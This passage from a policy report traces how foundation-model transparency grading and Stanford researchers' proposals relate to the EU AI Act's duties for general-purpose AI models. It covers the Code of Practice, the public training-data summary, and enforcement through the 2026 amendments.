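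Some of the decline, however, happened because AI21 Labs and others stopped publishing information they had once made public. Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14, while Amazon lost 2 and Google 6. Every company faced the new indicators, so these differences suggest that harder questions were not the only cause.

Comparing the index with the June 2023 grades is harder still. The June 2023 average of 42% and the December 2025 average of 41% are close only by coincidence. The twelve scales behind the earlier grades were based on a draft law and included an item on EU countries but nothing on, for example, how companies pay data workers. Only five of the ten original providers appear in the 2025 edition (OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and AI21 Labs), and the developers of BLOOM and GPT-NeoX, which scored highest in June 2023, are not among them.

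It is safer to follow particular companies and topics. AI21 Labs scored 8 out of 48 in June 2023, then 25 out of 100 that October and 66 in 2025, so its poor start did not reflect a permanent obstacle. Among the six companies in all three editions of the index, Meta and OpenAI ranked highest in 2023 but lowest by 2025. Training data was a weak point every time.

The gap between open and closed developers has also changed. In 2025 the five open developers averaged about 50 points and the eight closed ones about 35. The open developers led in every part of the index, including distribution and use, whereas closed models had done better on deployment in June 2023. But IBM and AI21 Labs raised the open average. The other three, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, averaged only 30, though their open models are far more influential.

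How much a company discloses may depend more on its type of customer than on whether it releases its weights. Four companies that sell mainly to businesses averaged about five times as many points as the rest for information on data, compute and other resources. A plausible explanation is that corporate buyers can ask for documentation before signing a contract, which gives them leverage that users of a free chatbot lack.

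### Other assessments in 2026

*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, graded 39 models on 21 documentation questions based on the AI Act. They averaged 26.9 out of 42, or 64%. Apertus 70B, which the Swiss AI initiative designed with the Act in mind, came first with 38. *MÖVE* scored models rather than companies, so a provider with several well-documented models counted several times, and the higher average does not mean that disclosure had recovered since December. All ten of its top models were downloadable.

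The AI Accountability Lab in Dublin assessed 39 of the public training data summaries that EU law now requires and found that 20 more were missing, according to its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*. Many of the published summaries were vague. Microsoft, for instance, wrote that it "may use" a certain method to filter out illegal content, so a rights holder can't tell whether it did. Providers also rarely explained how they chose public sources that did not contain copyrighted material.

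A few summaries were much better. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* gives its highest grades mostly to small European developers such as Pleias and OpenLLM France. Aleph Alpha's Luminous had scored 0 on both data sources and copyrighted data in June 2023. The company's newer model, Kolibri-1, received an A+ for transparency but only a C+ for the usefulness of its summary.

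## From the draft to the final rules, and what influence can be shown

### Advice and dispute in 2023

The grades came out just before the trilogue, when negotiators could still change the rules for foundation models. Bommasani and colleagues advised EU lawmakers on performance reporting, disclosure of how people use models, and technical staff for enforcement. Parliament's draft treated all foundation model providers alike, but the graders proposed limiting the usage disclosure rule to the most influential ones. They took this idea from the EU's Digital Services Act, which places special duties on very large online platforms.

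On 5 July 2023, Bommasani raised some of his criticisms with Dragoş Tudorache, one of the negotiators, at a panel summarised in Stanford HAI's *Analyzing the European Union AI Act* (2023). He said the draft took no account of what people use a model for, although medical advice may call for more testing than entertainment. He also objected that it gave researchers no access to models to evaluate them. Tudorache promised to take up the question of access.

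By late November the talks had stalled over foundation models. Spain, which then held the Council presidency, wanted two tiers, with stricter duties for "high-impact" models. The law firm Akin's summary, *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023), describes the enforcement plan Spain proposed on 7 November. Under this plan, the Commission alone would investigate breaches of certain duties, and it could demand access to a model. It would also have to test high-impact models with red teams, groups that attack a system to find its weaknesses. France, Germany and Italy preferred "mandatory self-regulation" with minimal requirements.

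Stanford CRFM reported at the time that companies also disagreed. The French developer Mistral AI complained about the burden of complying, and members of the trade association DigitalEurope opposed a two-tier system. But the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small and medium-sized firms, wanted requirements for foundation models. Many small firms, like Khan Academy, build products on other companies' models and have little power to make the developers share information.

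### Stanford's compromise proposal

On 1 December 2023, Stanford CRFM published its own proposal for the foundation model rules. The researchers presented it as common ground between the negotiators, not as their ideal regulation.

Every commercial provider would register its models in a public EU database and publish a transparency report. Most of the report came from Parliament's draft, but the researchers reworded several items in ways that would have eased problems from the June grading:

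- **Compute:** Providers would state computing power in FLOPs and hardware as a number of chips.
- **Energy:** A provider without figures for energy and emissions could instead say who ran the hardware and where, so that others could make an estimate.
- **Risks:** A provider would explain why remaining risks "are not mitigated", not why they "cannot be mitigated". It could then admit that a fix was possible but too expensive.
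- **Training data:** Providers would summarise all their data, including its size, without separating out copyrighted works.

Providers of high-impact models would also have to take measures such as data governance, cybersecurity and red-teaming, and give approved independent auditors access to their models. Users and other outsiders could report harms, and a central government platform would collect the reports. A model would enter this tier because of its demonstrated effect on society, which the EU might measure by its number of customers, users or queries, or by how many applications relied on it.

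The researchers argued that the transparency report would cost providers little. They rated the cost of most items as "minimal", and that of data sources, the data summary, and risks and mitigations as "some". These informal estimates left out legal fees, which may be the main cost of disclosing training data, given the risk of copyright suits. The researchers acknowledged that disclosing data sources might require legal review. They also rated the cost of evaluations as minimal, reasoning that developers already test their models for business reasons. This is plausible for standard benchmarks, but less so for tests of misuse, which providers rarely reported in June.

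### What became of the graded duties

The three institutions reached a political agreement later in December, and the Act became law in 2024. It uses the term "general-purpose AI (GPAI) model" for roughly what Parliament had called a foundation model. All providers of these models have some duties, and providers of models with "systemic risk" have more. By default, a model counts as having systemic risk if its training took at least 10²⁵ FLOPs. In their August 2024 comparison of the texts, Bommasani and colleagues listed eight models that met this threshold by outside estimates, including GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B.

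The table traces the twelve graded duties into the final law. Its sources are the European Commission's *Article 53* and *Annex XII*, which reproduce the official text, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XI* and *Article 55*. "Authorities" means national regulators and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises GPAI models. They receive the documentation only on request.

| Graded duty | What the final Act requires | Who receives the information |
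|---|---|---|
| Data sources | A summary of training content (Article 53); the type and origin of the data (Annexes XI and XII) | The public gets the summary; authorities and downstream providers get the documentation |
| Data governance | A description of how the provider selected and filtered data and checked it for bias (Annex XI), but no general ban on using ungoverned data | Authorities; downstream providers get the filtering methods |
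| Copyrighted data | No separate summary of copyrighted works; a policy for complying with copyright law (Article 53) | The public gets only the general training summary |
| Compute | Computing power and training time (Annex XI); number of parameters (Annexes XI and XII) | Authorities; downstream providers get only the number of parameters |
| Energy | Known or estimated consumption (Annex XI), but no duty to save energy | Authorities |
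| Capabilities and limitations | Documentation that gives a "good understanding" of both (Article 53) | Downstream providers |
| Risks and mitigations | Assessment and mitigation of systemic risks, for systemic-risk models only (Article 55) | Article 55 names no recipient |
| Evaluations | Results (Article 53); for systemic-risk models, also the criteria, metrics and methods (Annex XI) | Authorities |
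| Testing | A description of the testing process (Article 53); for systemic-risk models, adversarial testing (Article 55) | Authorities |
| Machine-generated content | Marking of output from generative AI systems (Article 50) | People and software that encounter the output |
| Member states | No list of countries; methods of distribution (Annexes XI and XII) | Authorities and downstream providers |
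| Downstream documentation | Documentation with set minimum contents (Article 53 and Annex XII) | Downstream providers |

The final Act still requires much of the information in Parliament's draft, but providers no longer have to make most of it public. Bommasani and colleagues counted 25 requirements in the final Act and found only one GPAI-specific disclosure that providers owe to the public, the summary of training data. Most of the other required information goes to governments or downstream providers. A company could therefore meet all its legal duties on compute and energy and still score 0 on both of the June 2023 scales, because an outside grader would not see what it had disclosed.

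One argument for confidential disclosure is that a company may give a regulator details it would never show its rivals, and Article 53 protects any trade secrets among them. Confidentiality also addresses OpenAI's two reasons for withholding the details of GPT-4, competition and safety. But because so few people can see the information, the benefit depends heavily on whether regulators ask for it and have the skill to use it. Bommasani and colleagues doubted that disclosure to so few people would make companies much more accountable.

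The duties to act also became narrower. A provider whose model has no systemic risk has only one such duty, which concerns copyright law. If the provider releases that model under a free and open-source licence and makes its weights and architecture public, it doesn't have to prepare the documentation for authorities or downstream providers. Parliament's draft gave open foundation models no such exemption.

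### The evidence for influence

Parliament had adopted its duties for foundation models before the grades appeared, so the grades could at most have influenced what the negotiators kept, changed or dropped over the following six months.

The grades reached people in politics. Axios reported that the study would feature in a hearing of the US House Science Committee that June. In Brussels, Euractiv interviewed Klyman and Bommasani for its technology podcast about which requirements were hardest to meet and how the law might be improved. Bommasani and colleagues later wrote that they had "extensively engaged with EU legislators" in the months after the grading. That is their own account, and it does not link any conversation to a particular provision.

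The July panel is firmer evidence, because Tudorache, a negotiator, responded to a request there with a promise. But the final Act contains no right of access for outside researchers, though Tudorache may have raised the issue and lost. No published statement by a negotiator or a member of Parliament's staff appears to credit the Stanford work with any part of the Act.

Similarities between the December proposal and the Act are even weaker evidence of influence. Both have two tiers, but Spain and the Commission had already proposed that structure, and the Stanford researchers described theirs as "in line with Spain". Negotiators could easily have ended up with two tiers without reading the Stanford proposal.

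The training-data summary is a better candidate for Stanford's influence. Parliament's draft required a summary of copyrighted data, whereas the Stanford proposal and the Act both call for a summary of training data in general. Bommasani and colleagues say the two texts "match exactly" in this simplification. However, Parliament's draft also required a description of all data sources, so a negotiator could have combined the two duties without advice from Stanford. Anyone might also have noticed that a general summary spares companies from having to decide which of their sources are under copyright. The match doesn't prove influence, and dated negotiating drafts would be needed to show which text came first.

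The negotiators also left out much of what was distinctive in the proposal, including its main feature, public transparency reports. They gave independent auditors no right of access and created no way for users to report harms. Providers of systemic-risk models must report serious incidents to the AI Office themselves, so the Office may not hear about harms that a provider misses.

They also made computing power the default test for the upper tier, although the Stanford researchers had wanted to use demonstrated impact. If a hypothetical company, Larkspur AI, trained its model on 1,000 A100 chips for 40 days, those chips could perform at most about 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the threshold. The model would not enter the upper tier automatically even if it became the most popular in Europe, whereas its popularity could have put it there under the Stanford plan.

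Each test has a weakness. A developer can estimate computing power before releasing a model, but that estimate is a poor guide to how many people will depend on it. The number of users measures a model's reach, but only after release, when the model may already have caused harm. The Act partly combines the two by letting the AI Office also consider the number of business users and registered end-users when it designates a model. The researchers had accepted other measures as a fallback if the EU could find no good way to measure impact.

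### A grader helps write the Code of Practice

Rishi Bommasani, a member of the Stanford team, later had a formal role in the EU's work. The Act called for codes of practice to help providers comply, and the AI Office appointed independent experts to lead the drafting, as the European Commission explains. The first draft, by Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, lists Bommasani as a vice-chair of Working Group 1. He and Nuria Oliver are the only people named on the cover of the final Transparency Chapter. Marietje Schaake, a Stanford policy fellow and former member of the European Parliament, chaired Working Group 4. She had commented on the June 2023 grading and moderated the panel with Tudorache.

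The appointment is much better evidence of influence than similar wording, but it concerns the Code and not the Act. By then the law had settled what providers must document and who may see it. The appointment also doesn't show that the June grades had any effect of their own, since Bommasani had done much other work on transparency, including the Foundation Model Transparency Index. He was also one of many contributors. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) credits 13 independent experts, with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders.

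The Code, finished in July 2025, is voluntary. A company that signs it can use it to show compliance, and one that doesn't must show compliance some other way. Under the Transparency Chapter, signatories complete a standard form for each model, except for open models without systemic risk. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the form covers:

- the source, type, scope and volume of the data, how the provider filtered it, and what it did about bias;
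- the computing power and energy used in training and in running the model;
- the model's architecture, size, intended uses and licence.

Signatories keep the form for at least ten years and give downstream providers the documentation they need within 14 days of a request, unless they have a legitimate reason for delay. The Code encourages but does not require signatories to publish it.

The energy rule is now easier to meet than the June 2023 scale was. Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Energy and resource efficiency* that a provider that doesn't know how much energy a model consumed can base the figure on the computing resources used. Larkspur could therefore submit a rough estimate based on its chips and training time. The Commission may also set common methods for measuring compute and energy, which would address the disagreement over measurement that the graders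 found in 2023.

The Code also restores some of what the Act left out. In its Safety and Security Chapter, signatories with systemic-risk models agree to give enough independent evaluators free access to their most advanced versions, unless an equally safe model is already available. They also agree not to retaliate against evaluators who test in good faith and follow certain rules, such as handling sensitive data responsibly. This resembles what Bommasani had asked Tudorache for two years earlier. But only companies that choose to sign make these commitments, which appear in a different chapter from the one that lists Bommasani on its cover.

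### The public training summary

The summary of training content is compulsory even for open models. The European Commission published a template for it on 24 July 2025, after a consultation that drew over 430 responses, according to its *General FAQ*. Its stated purpose is to make training data more transparent and to help copyright holders and others with a legitimate interest to exercise their rights. Copyright therefore remains one of the main reasons for the summary, even though the Act no longer singles out copyrighted works.

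The European Commission's *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2025) covers the provider, the model, the kinds of data (such as text or images) and the overall size of the training data, among other things. It concerns only training content, so a company's figures on compute and energy remain in its confidential documentation. The Commission describes the template as a "common minimal baseline" in its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025).

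In 2024 Bommasani and colleagues hoped that this one public disclosure might still meaningfully improve transparency, because companies revealed so little about their data. The AI Accountability Lab's 2026 assessment only modestly supports that hope, since about a third of the summaries it expected were missing and many of the rest were vague. A standard form makes companies address the same topics, but it can't make their answers informative unless a regulator rejects the poor ones.

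### Enforcement and the 2026 amendments

The duties for GPAI models have applied since 2 August 2025, but providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. In *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, Stan (2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties by evaluating models, restricting their access to the market and fining providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. That maximum is higher than the one in Parliament's draft.

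The Commission's ability to use these powers well depends partly on its staff, as the graders warned in June 2023. Its evaluation unit had 36 people shortly before enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). That is a small team to check the documentation and test the models of the world's largest AI companies. In July 2026 EU lawmakers called on the Commission to give the AI Office adequate money and enough permanent staff with technical expertise, but they did so in a recital, which explains the law but creates no binding duty.

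The recital belongs to the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that amends the AI Act and took effect on 27 July 2026. Its largest changes concern high-risk AI systems, whose main duties it postpones to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. It left the duties in Article 53 as they were. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) did make some smaller changes that affect GPAI providers:

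- Companies whose generative systems were on the market before 2 August 2026 got four more months to start marking their output. That period ended on 2 December.
- The Commission no longer needs to approve a code of practice through an implementing act. Providers can rely on a code once it has been assessed as adequate, but following one does not create a legal presumption that they comply.
- The AI Office now has sole responsibility, with some exceptions, for supervising AI systems built on a GPAI model from the same corporate group. Previously this applied only when the same provider had developed both.
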